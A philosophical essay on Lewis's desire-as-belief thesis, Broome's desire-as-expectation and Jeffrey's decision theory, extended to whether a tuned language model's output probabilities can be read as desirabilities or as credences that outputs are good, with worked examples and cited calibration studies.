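Suppose the schoolteacher's snowy day with the school closed is good to degree 10, and her snowy day with the school open is good to degree 2. Given snow, these have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so the expected goodness of snow is 8. Jeffrey's formula gave the same figure, and in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* Bradley and Stefánsson show why it had to:

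1. Jeffrey's formula works for any way of dividing up the possibilities, so $V(A) = \sum_i P(G_i \mid A)\,V(A \text{ and } G_i)$.
2. $V(A \text{ and } G_i)$ is an average of the values of the worlds where $A$ is true and the world is good to degree $i$.
3. All of those worlds have a value of $i$, so their average is $i$.
4. Putting $i$ for $V(A \text{ and } G_i)$ in the first line gives Broome's equation.

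The third step assumes that the person values each world at exactly its degree of goodness. If $G_i$ just means "the worlds she values at $i$", this is true by definition. If goodness doesn't depend on what she wants, it is a real demand on her, and standard decision theory doesn't make it. (Causal decision theory yields a similar equation by the same steps, with counterfactual suppositions in place of conditional probabilities.)

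Lewis's proofs don't apply to the equation, because both sides depend only on the worlds in $A$. Evidence such as "$A$ or Å" changes the probability of $A$ without changing the relative probabilities of those worlds, so it changes neither side.

The equation also fits an example that Lewis used in 1988 and that Piller discusses in *Doing What Is Best*. Stanley has often escaped the anger of pirates by claiming to be an orphan. Frederic finds out that Stanley isn't one. He now thinks the pirates are more likely to be angry with Stanley, and he also thinks Stanley deserves it, so he wants their anger more than before. Lewis showed that under the desire-as-belief thesis no evidence could change both Frederic's credence in the pirates' anger and his desire for it. On Broome's view the discovery can change both, because it makes the pirates' anger more probable and, among the worlds where they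 are angry, shifts probability towards those where Stanley deserves it.

As Broome puts it, "an expectation is not a belief". The teacher's expected goodness for snow is 8, but none of her worlds is good to degree 8, so her credence that the world is good to that degree is zero.

### What Humeans and anti-Humeans still disagree about

According to Broome, Humeans and anti-Humeans can agree that desire should match expected goodness and still disagree about what makes a world good. Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine this, and anti-Humeans deny it. They will therefore disagree about the person who is certain that giving to charity is good but has no desire for anyone to give. A Humean will say that she satisfies the equation, because worlds with more giving are no better by her standards. An anti-Humean will say that she violates it, because she values those worlds at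 less than their goodness.

Broome's anti-Humean holds that we sometimes act on our beliefs about what would be good, together with our other beliefs, and that these beliefs produce the only desires involved. Piller agrees with this description but asks how anyone could state it precisely without something like the desire-as-belief thesis. Broome thinks no one should accept that thesis, but Piller thinks everyone should, provided it is formulated to handle degrees of goodness correctly.

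Piller distinguishes the degree to which $A$ is valuable, VAL($A$), from the degree to which a person desires it, DES($A$). His anti-Humean requires that if she is certain that VAL($A$) is $j$, then DES($A$) is $j$. Piller adds that VAL, like DES, must be an expectation, even for someone who thinks value is objective. A lottery ticket becomes more valuable when the organisers announce that it has won, so its value beforehand must have depended on its chance of winning. Lewis's proof relies on credences and expectations responding differently to evidence. Piller's requirement relates an expectation to a belief *about* an expectation, and he thinks this removes the difference.

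If VAL uses the person's own probabilities, Piller's requirement adds little to Broome's equation except that she should know her own expectations. Both views are anti-Humean in requiring her to value complete worlds by how good they are, which Jeffrey's theory does not require.

### One proposition for everything

If a world is either good or not, with no degrees in between, Broome's sum has only one term left:

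$$V(A) = P(G \mid A),$$

where $G$ is the proposition that the world is good. The desire-as-belief thesis gives each $A$ its own goodness proposition. Here the same $G$ serves for everything, and $A$ comes in only as the condition. (Campbell's argument led to the same equation, with $H$ for $G$.)

Lewis called this view "desire by necessity" and in 1996 dismissed it, without claiming to refute it, as "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". He said little more, but the name and the equation suggest a reason. Substituting $G$ for $A$ gives $V(G) = P(G \mid G) = 1$, so every rational person must desire $G$ as much as it's possible to desire anything, whatever she believes. She uses her beliefs only to judge which things make $G$ more likely, which is the role Hume gave to belief. The anti-Humean wanted some beliefs to bring desires with them, but this equation instead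 requires one desire that doesn't depend on belief at all.

If $G$ can differ from person to person, as Campbell proposes, the desire is no longer compulsory. A Humean can then also accept the equation by taking $G$ to be whatever she happens to want most.

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed an equation that looks similar but keeps a separate goodness proposition for each $A$:

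$$V(A) = P(\text{Å} \mid A).$$

His idea is that you should judge a possible outcome on the assumption that it actually happens. In his example, Price is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha, and money is the only thing he enjoys. He thinks it would be good if she died this year if and only if he would then inherit a fortune. There will be a fortune to inherit unless there is a recession. Agatha would hate to die in a falling market, so she will try to stay alive if there is a recession.

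Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a recession is 1/2, and that Agatha's probability of dying is 1/4 if there is a recession and 3/4 if there isn't. Price's credence that her death would be good is then 1/2. But her death would be evidence against a recession, so his credence that it would be good, *given that it happens*, is 3/4. If he values inheriting at 1 and not inheriting at 0, Jeffrey's formula also gives her death a desirability of 3/4. Price's equation therefore gives the right answer, while the desire-as-belief thesis gives 1/2, which is wrong even before anyone learns anything.

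Hájek and Pettit quote Lewis's observation that the desire-as-belief thesis is equivalent to Price's equation plus the claim that $A$ and Å are independent. Lewis's 1996 proof uses "$A$ or Å" to refute the independence claim, which Price doesn't make.

Piller objects that Price's equation gives strange results for people who think that our world contains everything good and nothing else. Suppose they give $A$ a credence of 1/2. They are sure that the result will be good whether or not $A$ is true, so Price's equation gives both $A$ and not-$A$ a desirability of 1. Piller thinks they should rate $A$ at 1/2 and that they can't consistently believe both $A$ and its negation to be good. But every world they consider possible is perfect, so Jeffrey's formula also gives 1 to both. Both formulas imply that no news could disappoint these people, which seems right given what they believe.

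A more serious problem is that Price's equation turns into desire by necessity if it applies to every proposition. Let $A$ be true in just one world, $w$. Then $P(\text{Å} \mid A)$ is 1 if Å is true in $w$ and 0 if it isn't, so the value of $w$ must be 1 or 0. Let $G$ contain all the worlds with a value of 1, which are the worlds that are good overall. Jeffrey's formula then gives $V(A) = P(G \mid A)$ for every $A$, so $P(\text{Å} \mid A)$ must equal $P(G \mid A)$ for every rational credence function. This requires that, among the worlds where $A$ is true, "$A$ is good" is true in exactly those that belong to $G$.

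This doesn't matter for Aunt Agatha's death, because Price cares only about money, but it does matter for most other things. Piller points out that "you are happy and two plus two is four" describes something good because it's good that you are happy, although the arithmetic is neither good nor bad. Since two plus two is four in every world, Price's equation implies that whenever the world is good, it is good that two plus two is four. Piller notes that Lewis also criticised Price's proposal in 1996, using three lemmas about goodness propositions.

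### Two friends overboard

Bradley and Stefánsson object to two-level goodness on grounds unrelated to learning. You are sailing with two close friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard and will drown unless someone rescues them. You have a credence of, say, 0.99 that it would be good if Ann survived, and the same for Bob. You also find it about twice as desirable that both survive as that Ann does.

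If you are 99% certain that Ann's survival would be good, then under the desire-as-belief thesis it has a desirability of 0.99. If a second person's survival is equally desirable and the two values add, the survival of both has a desirability of about 1.98. This would also have to be your credence that the survival of both would be good, but a credence can't be higher than 1. The problem is that the thesis uses the same number for how certain you are that something is good and how good you think it is, which are different things.

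"Twice as desirable" only makes sense if desirability has a natural zero, which it usually lacks. Under the thesis it has one, because something that is certainly not good must have a desirability of 0. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, if it is certainly bad for both friends to drown, the claim means roughly that you would be indifferent between Ann's certain survival and a fair coin toss that decides whether both survive or neither does.

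The exact factor depends on Bob's chances. If you value two survivors at 1, one at 1/2 and none at 0, and Bob's probability of surviving is $q$ whether or not Ann does, then Ann's survival has a desirability of $(1+q)/2$. This is close to 1/2 when a rescue is unlikely, which is the case Bradley and Stefánsson have in mind. If $q$ is 1/2, the survival of both is a third more desirable than Ann's survival, and 0.99 × 4/3 is 1.32, which is still above 1.

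A defender of the thesis could reply that some of these attitudes are irrational and insist on a lower credence that it would be good if Ann survived. But to leave room for doubling, that credence would have to be no more than 1/2, so you could be no surer that her survival would be good than that a fair coin will land heads. With six friends in the water, the limit would be 1/6. Insisting on a lower *desirability* for Ann's survival has the same result, because the thesis equates desirability with credence in goodness.

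She might say instead that saving both friends shouldn't seem much better than saving one. If your credences in goodness are 0.90 for saving Ann and 0.95 for saving both, the thesis makes saving both only about 5% more desirable. But after pulling Ann into the boat, you would still take serious risks to reach Bob, and that doesn't seem irrational.

The same case counts against the causal version of the thesis, because the consequences of saving both are about twice as valuable as those of saving one.

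The equation $V(A) = P(G \mid A)$ does a little better, because it doesn't use your credence that Ann's survival would be good. But it still allows only two values for worlds, so a world where only Ann survives must be either as good as one where both survive or as bad as one where both drown. You could put some of these worlds in $G$ and leave others out, but then you would have to care a great deal about which kind of world you were in, although the same friend drowns in both. Broome's equation allows a third value, so it can give the three outcomes desirabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1.

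### Levels that move

Broome's equation causes a particular problem for Bradley and Stefánsson. They reject Invariance, so they think learning $A$ usually changes $V(A)$. But learning $A$ doesn't change $P(G_i \mid A)$. If the equation is true before an agent learns $A$, it seems it must be false afterwards.

Their solution is to let $G_i$ stand for different sets of worlds at different times. They treat it as a function of the person's current desirabilities, so that $G_i(V)$ is the set of worlds $w$ with $V(w) = i$. The case of the schoolteacher illustrates this.

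| | Original value | Zero at the tautology | Zero reset after she learns that it is snowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, school closed | 10 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Snow, school open | 2 | −2.8 | −6 |
| Dry, school open | 4 | −0.8 | no longer possible |
| Desirability of snow | 8 | 3.2 | 0 |

Before she learns that it is snowing, "the world is good to degree 5.2" picks out the world where the school is closed; afterwards, "the world is good to degree 2" does. That world's probability given snow is 0.75 throughout. The expected goodness of snow is 0.75 × 5.2 − 0.25 × 2.8 = 3.2 before and 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0 after, so Broome's equation holds both times.

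Bradley and Stefánsson also give a political example. You think a Liberal Democrat victory in the next British election would be very bad. Then you hear the party's leader set out its policies and decide that a victory wouldn't be so bad. Bradley and Stefánsson say that a victory still contains the same worlds but now lies in a better part of the goodness scale. But on their own description, the speech makes the better of these worlds more probable. This alone raises the expected goodness of a victory, so the example doesn't require any world's level of goodness to change.

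In the teacher's case, the move only subtracts the same amount from every remaining world. Someone who keeps to a single scale, as Schwarz advises, can leave the levels unchanged. Bradley and Stefánsson claim that Jeffrey's theory is contradictory unless goodness is indexical, but the contradiction depends on the convention that the tautology's desirability never changes. They present their result as support for Hájek and Pettit's indexical view of goodness, but they say that the pair's version has only two levels and so fails in the drowning case.

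Bradley and Stefánsson argue that levels can move with a person's desires and still belong to an anti-Humean theory. They say that Broome's anti-Humean doesn't deny that people act on desires. She holds that some desires come from beliefs alone, and she can say the same about a shift in the levels if a change in belief caused it.

Graham Oddie reached a related view by a different argument. From the numbers above, Price can work out with certainty that his aunt's death is good to degree 3/4. If he then learns that there is a recession, he should be certain that her death is good to degree 0. But conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1. Piller reports Oddie's conclusion that beliefs about degrees of goodness don't change by conditionalization. Oddie compares them to the belief that it is raining, which can be certainly false on Monday and certainly true on Tuesday.

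Piller thinks conditionalization is not to blame. Suppose evidence raises your credence in some claim from 1/2 to 3/4. You were certain that your credence was 1/2, and now you are certain that it is 3/4. You haven't reversed your opinion on any one question, because what your opinion was about has changed. He thinks a belief about how good something is works the same way, because it is a belief about an expectation.

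Broome's equation avoids the puzzle because it assigns degrees of goodness to complete worlds. A world where Agatha dies in a recession has level 0 both before and after Price hears about the economy, and the figure of 3/4 was only an average over worlds.

### Conditionals again

Bradley and Stefánsson would also like to keep the many-level version of the desire-as-belief thesis, $V(A) = \sum_i i\,P(\text{Å}_i)$, which they call the generalized thesis. It agrees with Broome's equation if $P(\text{Å}_i) = P(G_i \mid A)$ for every level. Broome says that we should not accept this condition, because of what Lewis proved about conditionals in 1976, even though "$A$ is good to degree $i$" sounds a lot like "if $A$ is true, the world is good to degree $i$". Lewis's proof has a short two-level version. Suppose that $P(\text{Å}) = P(G \mid A)$ for every rational credence function, with Å and $G$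 fixed, and that $A$ might be true whether or not $G$ is.

1. If the person learned $G$, her credence in Å would be $P(G \mid A \text{ and } G)$, which is 1.
2. If she learned not-$G$, it would be $P(G \mid A \text{ and not-}G)$, which is 0.
3. Her credence in Å today is the average of these two, weighted by $P(G)$ and $P(\text{not-}G)$, so $P(\text{Å}) = P(G)$.
4. Therefore $P(G \mid A) = P(G)$.

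In other words, $A$ makes no difference to whether the world is good. The proof works for every $A$ about which she is unsure in this way, so none of these propositions would be good or bad news. For example, Aunt Agatha's death could not be evidence that her nephew is about to be rich. The conclusion would be the same with more than two levels, where the person could learn which level is true.

If you replace Å with "if $A$, then $B$" and $G$ with $B$, the four steps show that the probability of a conditional can't always equal the corresponding conditional probability. In *Triviality Pursuit*, Hájek says that the thesis that they are always equal has had many supposed refutations and several revivals, and he adds a new refutation. Russell and Hawthorne reduce the arguments about conditionals and goodness to a common core and build parallel arguments for other words, including "might".

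Bradley and Stefánsson reply that these proofs keep the content of Å$_i$ fixed. They think that if $G_i$ can stand for different worlds after a person learns something, then Å$_i$ can too. But renumbering the levels, which was enough for Broome's equation, doesn't save the generalized thesis. In the earlier six-combination example, the evidence left the expected level of $A$'s goodness 0.125 above the desirability of $A$. Moving the zero subtracts the same number from both, so the gap remains.

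The gap closes only if worlds move in or out of Å$_i$ relative to one another as the person learns, which is the stronger kind of relativity that Hájek and Pettit proposed. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the contents of these propositions change, but they describe the change mainly by its required result, that the expected goodness of $A$ equals its new desirability. That makes the generalized thesis consistent, but it doesn't provide an independent way to work out what "$A$ is good" means after the next piece of evidence. Broome's equation doesn't need one because it doesn't involve the goodness of $A$.

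### A triviality result for expectation

Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, argues that desire-as-expectation has a triviality problem of its own. He shows that the thesis and three other reasonable conditions can be satisfied together only in trivial cases. Someone who holds the thesis in nontrivial cases must therefore reject at least one of the other conditions.

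That depends on what she means by the levels. If $G_i$ is just the set of worlds that she herself values at $i$, Broome's equation follows from Jeffrey's formula. If she keeps the formula, she must then keep the equation and reject one of the other conditions. But if the levels are the same for every rational person, as in Lewis's desire by necessity, the thesis goes beyond Jeffrey's formula. She could then keep the formula and all three conditions, and let different people rank worlds differently. A Humean would gladly accept this, but an anti-Humean would have to give up the requirement that all rational people rank worlds the same way, which made her version of the thesis anti-Humean.

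The principle that Bradley and Stefánsson call the Principal Moral Principle looks reasonable alongside Broome's equation. Under this principle, the desirability of $A$, given that $A$ is good to degree $i$, is $i$. Lewis relied on something like it when he said that everlasting pain would be good if pain were the sole good. Bradley and Stefánsson refer to Nissan-Rozen for a discussion of the principle.

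The case of Ann and Bob is a problem for this principle. Suppose that the principle holds for every rational credence function and that the scale stays fixed, with two survivors at 1, one at 1/2 and none at 0. For someone who is certain that both friends survive, Ann's survival has a desirability of 1, because no other outcome is left to average over, so the principle implies that her survival is good to degree 1. For someone who is certain that only Ann survives, the principle implies that her survival is good to degree 1/2. Yet Ann's survival seems equally good in both cases.

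We could say that her survival adds 1/2 in each case, from 1/2 to 1 or from 0 to 1/2, if we compare the outcome with what would have happened had she drowned. Jeffrey's $V$ makes no such comparison, so the principle is easier to give up than Broome's equation. The principle holds if "$A$ is good to degree $i$" means that a world with $A$ in it is good to that degree overall, but not if it means that $A$ does that much good.

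### Whether Lewis had the right opponent

Some philosophers have denied that anti-Humeans ever held the desire-as-belief thesis. Ruth Weintraub argued in 2007 that no sensible anti-Humean would endorse Lewis's formulation, and in 2010 Daskal offered a replacement that he takes to escape arguments like Lewis's. Bradley and Stefánsson credit Weintraub with the point that the thesis is interesting only as a claim about rationality. We wouldn't need decision theory to refute it as a claim about how people actually are, because we all know people who fail to want what they think is good.

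Hájek and Pettit point out that Lewis promised in 1988 to defend Humeanism only "against one sort of opponent". They also think that he later gave the anti-Humean a grander ambition by suggesting that her real aim was to show that ethics is objective. Bradley and Stefánsson add that even if an exact equation between desire and credence fails, desires could still have some other fixed connection to beliefs about the good, and they offer Broome's thesis as a candidate.

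Piller objects that Lewis's argument would prove too much. Someone may think carefully about what to do, conclude that one option is best and therefore want to take it. An egoist can reason like this about what is best for herself, and so can a follower of decision theory who calculates which option has the highest expected utility. Piller says that if no belief could rationally require a desire, nobody could reflectively follow any correct theory of rational action, including the one Lewis favoured.

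Lewis's proof doesn't have that consequence. It rules out a fixed proposition Å whose credence always equals the desirability of $A$. The person in Piller's example only needs to rank her options by their expected goodness and know how she has ranked them. When she learns something new, she can recalculate the expectations, and a different option may come out best. Her desire then changes along with her belief about which option is best, and she has followed both Jeffrey's formula and conditionalization.

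## Whether an output's probability can also be its desirability

The occurrence and goodness readings of a tuned model both take an output's tuned probability to be its desirability. The occurrence reading also takes it to be a credence that the output occurs, and the goodness reading takes it to be a credence that the output is good. Lewis's proofs all depend on a person learning something, but we can test these readings using a single distribution at a single moment. Although Lewis and his critics don't discuss language models, Jeffrey's formula applies to any outputs that have probabilities and values.

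### Adding and averaging

Take two outputs, $A$ and $B$, that can't both occur, and let their probabilities $a$ and $b$ be greater than zero. The probability of "$A$ or $B$" is $a + b$. By Jeffrey's formula, its desirability is

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{a\,V(A) + b\,V(B)}{a + b}.$$

Now suppose that desirability equals probability for $A$, for $B$ and for "$A$ or $B$". Then

$$a + b = \frac{a^2 + b^2}{a + b}.$$

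Multiplying both sides by $a + b$ gives $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + b^2$, so $2ab = 0$ and at least one of the two outputs must have a probability of zero. The occurrence reading therefore can't hold for two outputs that each have a nonzero probability and also for the proposition that the model will choose one of them.

Suppose a model answers the question about the job offer with "Yes" (probability 0.6) or "No" (0.4). If these probabilities are also desirabilities, the desirability of "Yes or No" is their weighted average, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. But the model is certain to give one of these answers, so the probability of "Yes or No" is 1. On the occurrence reading, "Yes or No" would therefore also have the highest possible desirability, even though it tells you nothing new.

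Desirability also can't be a strictly increasing function of probability, such as its logarithm, which developers often use to compare outputs. "$A$ or $B$" is more probable than $A$ and more probable than $B$, so any such function makes it more desirable than both. But its desirability has to be a weighted average of theirs, which can't be higher than both. In the job example, the logarithms of 0.6 and 0.4 are −0.51 and −0.92, and their weighted average is −0.67, while the logarithm of 1 is 0. A strictly decreasing function, for someone who likes surprises, fails too, because it makes "$A$ or $B$" less desirable than both.

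This part of the argument doesn't need numbers for desirability. Jeffrey's averaging axiom, which is about preferences alone, is that a proposition can't be better or worse than all the ways it could come true. Nobody who obeys it can always prefer the more probable of two propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also explains that one preference ordering can fit two probability functions that disagree about which propositions are more probable. This couldn't happen if preference followed probability, because the ordering would then determine which propositions are more probable.

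We can also drop the requirement that the function increases. Suppose some rule $f$ turns probabilities into desirabilities and works for every distribution. Take a model with $n$ equally probable outputs. Each has probability $1/n$, so its desirability is $f(1/n)$. Any set of these outputs has the same desirability, since a set's desirability is an average of its members' desirabilities. But a set of $k$ outputs has probability $k/n$, so $f(k/n) = f(1/n)$. When $k = n$, this gives $f(1/n) = f(1)$. So $f$ gives every fraction the same value, and the rule works only for someone who is indifferent to everything. This is a triviality result like Lewis's, but its proof doesn't involve updating on new information.

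In the earlier example with three outputs, the tuned probabilities were 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421, and the weights $\exp(r/\beta)$ were 1, 2 and 4.

| | Tuned probability | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| First or second output | 0.579 | 1.375 |
| Third output | 0.421 | 4 |

The average of 1.375 uses the base probabilities: (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) / 0.8. The tuned probabilities would give 1.545, and no probabilities could give more than 2. Someone who wants an output with a high weight should be sorry to hear that the model will produce the first or the second, although that is the more probable outcome. The products of base probability and weight can be added (0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1), and dividing their sum by the combined base probability, 0.8, gives the average.

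A language model often assigns probabilities to sets of outputs. The probability that an answer begins with "Yes" is the sum of the probabilities of "Yes, take it", "Yes, but ask for more money" and every other answer that starts this way. An opening word is therefore at least as probable as any complete answer that begins with it. On the occurrence reading, this makes "the answer will begin with 'Yes'" at least as good as the best answer that begins with "Yes".

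A defender could apply the occurrence reading only to complete outputs and use Jeffrey's formula for everything else. Jeffrey's theory lets worlds have any numbers as their values, including the tuned probabilities. The desirability of "first or second output" is then 0.29, below the third output's 0.421, and there is no contradiction. Korbak and colleagues mention frameworks, such as active inference, in which a probability distribution represents an agent's desired behaviour. The adding argument doesn't rule out using a distribution to record preferences among complete outputs. But the restricted reading makes desirability depend on how many different texts express the same answer.

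### One answer in several phrasings

The problem of multiple phrasings came up before tuned models were widely used. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied how GPT-2 and GPT-3, without any further training, answered multiple-choice questions. In one question, a human wants to submerge himself in water, and the options for what he should use are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model is likely to put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't on the list, leaving less for "Whirlpool bath".

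"Surface Form Competition" uses the example of asking which North American country has the most people. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but a lower one if "USA" is reworded as "U.S. of A." The paper concludes that picking the most probable text favours answers with few paraphrases.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is the United States, and a model gives "Canada" a probability of 0.35, "United States" 0.30 and "USA" 0.25. The last two are the same answer, so the model names the United States with a probability of 0.55. If the occurrence reading covers sets of outputs, naming the United States is better than naming Canada although each way of naming it is worse, which violates the averaging axiom. If the reading covers only complete texts, the desirability of naming the United States is (0.30² + 0.25²) / 0.55 = 0.28, and Canada ranks higher because there are fewer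 ways to write it. Splitting "USA" into versions with and without full stops would lower the 0.28 further.

Tuning doesn't correct this, because two phrasings that earn the same reward keep the ratio of their base probabilities, however small $\beta$ is.

Developers can reduce the problem by listing the options in the prompt. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measure the competition as the total probability of the options' synonyms. Nobody can list every synonym, but their total can't exceed the probability left over from the listed options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of it belongs to synonyms of "puddle", that answer reaches only 0.45, and the choice doesn't change. With the options in the prompt and two worked examples, competition could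 have changed the instruction-tuned models' choice in at most 5% of cases.

A defender of the restricted occurrence reading could limit it to cases where each answer has one permitted wording. But Wiegreffe and colleagues found that for some models, including OPT 30B and a smaller version of GPT-3, listing the options raised the probability of the listed answers and made the models' choices less accurate. An output can become more probable because the prompt makes the expected wording clearer, regardless of how good the answer is.

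### More than one good answer

The goodness reading distinguishes the proposition that an output occurs from the proposition that it is good. Only one output can be the model's answer to a given prompt, though several could be good answers. The tuned probabilities have to sum to 1, however, so they behave like credences about which output occurs rather than about which outputs are good.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, use the example of someone asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. In 20 sampled answers, the model names acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times, and the other two answers are wrong. If these frequencies are roughly the model's probabilities, then on the goodness reading, the model has a credence of 0.3 that acetaminophen is a good answer and 0.6 that ibuprofen is. But you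 can be certain that both are good. Your credences would then sum to 2, while the probabilities of different answers can sum to at most 1.

Each output adds 1 to the number of good outputs in worlds where it is good and 0 in the others, so its average contribution across worlds, weighted by their probability, is the credence that it is good. The expected number of good outputs is therefore the sum of these credences. If tuned probabilities are those credences, they sum to 1, so the expected number of good outputs must be exactly 1. But a request for a short poem has an enormous number of good answers, and a multiple-choice question with a misprint may have no good option, even though a model that has to choose one still assigns the options a total probability of 1.

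One could weaken the reading so that tuned probabilities are only proportional to credences in goodness. Then the same probability can correspond to different credences for different prompts. Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to each of two headache drugs, and also to each of "heads" and "tails" when someone asks how a hidden coin landed. Your credence in goodness is 1 for each drug but 0.5 for each answer about the coin. Nobody could recover these credences from the tuned probabilities without already knowing how many good answers to expect.

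The tuning formula leads to the same conclusion, because only differences in reward affect the tuned distribution. Two answers with the same base probability get equal tuned probabilities whether they are equally excellent or equally useless. But a credence that an answer is good should be much higher for the excellent pair.

Tuned probabilities also reflect *how* good an answer is, which raises the same problem as the case of Ann and Bob in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*. People may be sure that two explanations of a theorem are both good and still much prefer one. The tuned model will then give the preferred explanation more probability than its base probability alone would suggest.

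Researchers have found that a model's confidence is harder to measure when a question has several good answers. Wang and colleagues built a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers each, and used it to compare several measures of confidence. Three of their results for Llama 3.1 70B, a tuned model from Meta, follow.

| Number of right answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
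| Accuracy (%) | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among sampled answers (%) | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether its answer is right (%) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

Agreement among samples estimates how probable the model's answer is as an output. It falls by 15 points as the number of right answers to a question rises, even though the model is right more often. When the researchers ask the model directly whether its answer is right, the probability it gives hardly changes. Agreement falls more for the larger models, apparently because they know more of the right answers and alternate between them. The drop is 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

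Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers, which gives a better measure of confidence when questions differ in how many right answers they have. Adding is correct for the probabilities of mutually exclusive outputs. But the sum describes a group of answers, and reading probabilities as credences about goodness requires a separate credence for each answer.

A model's separate credences in the possible answers to a question may not sum to 100%, even when only one answer is right. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six tuned models questions with four options, exactly one of them correct, and asked about each option in turn. The confidences for each question should have totaled 100%, but the totals averaged across the models ranged from about 135% to 315%, depending on how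 the researchers asked and whether they presented the option as the user's suggestion or as the model's own answer.

The options exclude one another, so reported confidences that total more than 1 are in error. Output probabilities can't have this error because they sum to 1 by construction. A model's probability of giving an answer can therefore differ from its reported confidence that the answer is right, even where the two should agree. How closely either matches the facts is a separate question of calibration.

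### When exactly one answer is right

If exactly one output is right, the expected number of right outputs is 1, so the normalization objection no longer applies. This is the best case for the goodness reading, which works surprisingly well here with a few more assumptions.

Suppose a developer has a large batch of questions that look alike to a model, each with three possible answers. The first answer is right for 70% of the questions, the second for 20% and the third for 10%, and nothing in a question's wording shows which answer is right. The right credences for any one question are therefore 70%, 20% and 10%. The base model picks each answer with a probability of 1/3, whichever is right. The table gives the probability of each combination of right answer and picked answer.

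| Output | First answer is right | Second answer is right | Third answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | **0.233** | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Second answer | 0.233 | **0.067** | 0.033 |
| Third answer | 0.233 | 0.067 | **0.033** |

A checker now discards every wrong output, which leaves the three cells in bold. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as the simplest way to sample from a distribution conditional on the output being acceptable. The remaining cells sum to 1/3, and dividing each by 1/3 gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the developer trains the model to imitate the outputs that passed, these three numbers become its tuned probabilities.

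Let a right answer have a value of 1 and a wrong one a value of 0. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of the first answer is 0.233 / 0.333 = 0.7. For every answer, then, the tuned probability equals both the credence that the answer is right and the answer's desirability. The three are still equal when the developer uses the tuned model on new questions of the same kind, because the model's choice of answer still carries no information about which one is right. In this case 0.7 is also the credence that the model will give the first answer, so the occurrence reading is also true of single answers.

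Tuned probability and desirability are no longer equal for "first or second answer". Its tuned probability is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is also the credence that one of the two answers is right. But its desirability, calculated from the table, is only (0.233 + 0.067) / 0.667 = 0.45, because the base model may have given one of these answers without giving the right one. Using the tuned model, which gives the first answer more often, raises the desirability to 0.59, still below 0.9.

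Choosing a different goodness proposition can't restore the equality either. Each cell in the table has a probability of 7/30, 2/30 or 1/30, so any proposition built from the cells has a credence that is a whole number of thirtieths, and 0.45 is 13.5 thirtieths. The match holds only for single answers, much like the restricted thesis that Bradley and List find least objectionable. This restriction is awkward for a language model because two answers may share their opening words. If the first two answers are "San Marino" and "San José" and the third is "Lima", the probability that the model begins with "San" is 0.9, but the desirability of its beginning with "San" is not 0.9.

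The match for single answers also requires the base model to pick each answer with equal probability, and its picks to carry no information about which answer is right. Suppose it instead picks the three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The checker then passes 0.35, 0.06 and 0.02 of all outputs, which makes the tuned probabilities 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. The credences and desirabilities are still 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

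Suppose instead that the base model has information that you lack, and picks the right answer with a probability of 0.6 and each wrong one with a probability of 0.2. The filter again produces 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. But learning that the base model picked the second answer is now evidence for that answer, so its desirability is 0.12 / 0.28 = 0.43, more than twice your credence of 0.2 that it is right.

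Developers often tune models by maximizing reward with a divergence penalty instead of filtering. If they tune the ignorant base model this way, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, only each answer's average reward over the batch matters, because the model can't distinguish between the questions. These averages are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the tuned probabilities are proportional to $\exp(0.7/\beta)$, $\exp(0.2/\beta)$ and $\exp(0.1/\beta)$.

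| | Filtering | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 0.5 | $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Second answer | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Third answer | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Share of questions answered correctly | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

No choice of $\beta$ reproduces the credences. Making the first answer 3.5 times as probable as the second requires a $\beta$ of about 0.40, but making the second twice as probable as the third requires a $\beta$ of about 0.14. The penalized method would give 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 if the reward for each answer were $\beta$ times the logarithm of the credence that it is right, but a checker that marks answers right or wrong doesn't supply that reward.

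The last row of the table gives developers a reason not to aim for probabilities that match the credences. A model whose probabilities match is right on 54% of the questions, because it often gives an answer that is probably wrong. A model that always gives the first answer is right on 70%. Its tuned probability for that answer is 1, but the credence that the answer is right and the answer's desirability are both still 0.7.

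## The ratio of tuned to base probability as expected goodness

The ratio reading derives desirability from the tuned probability divided by the base probability. When outputs are grouped into a set, their desirabilities average but their tuned probabilities add, so tuned probability alone can't be the desirability of every set. Base probabilities also add, so the ratio for a set is the average of its members' ratios, weighted by base probability. The ratio reading therefore works for sets of outputs as well as single ones, and it doesn't require exactly one output to be good.

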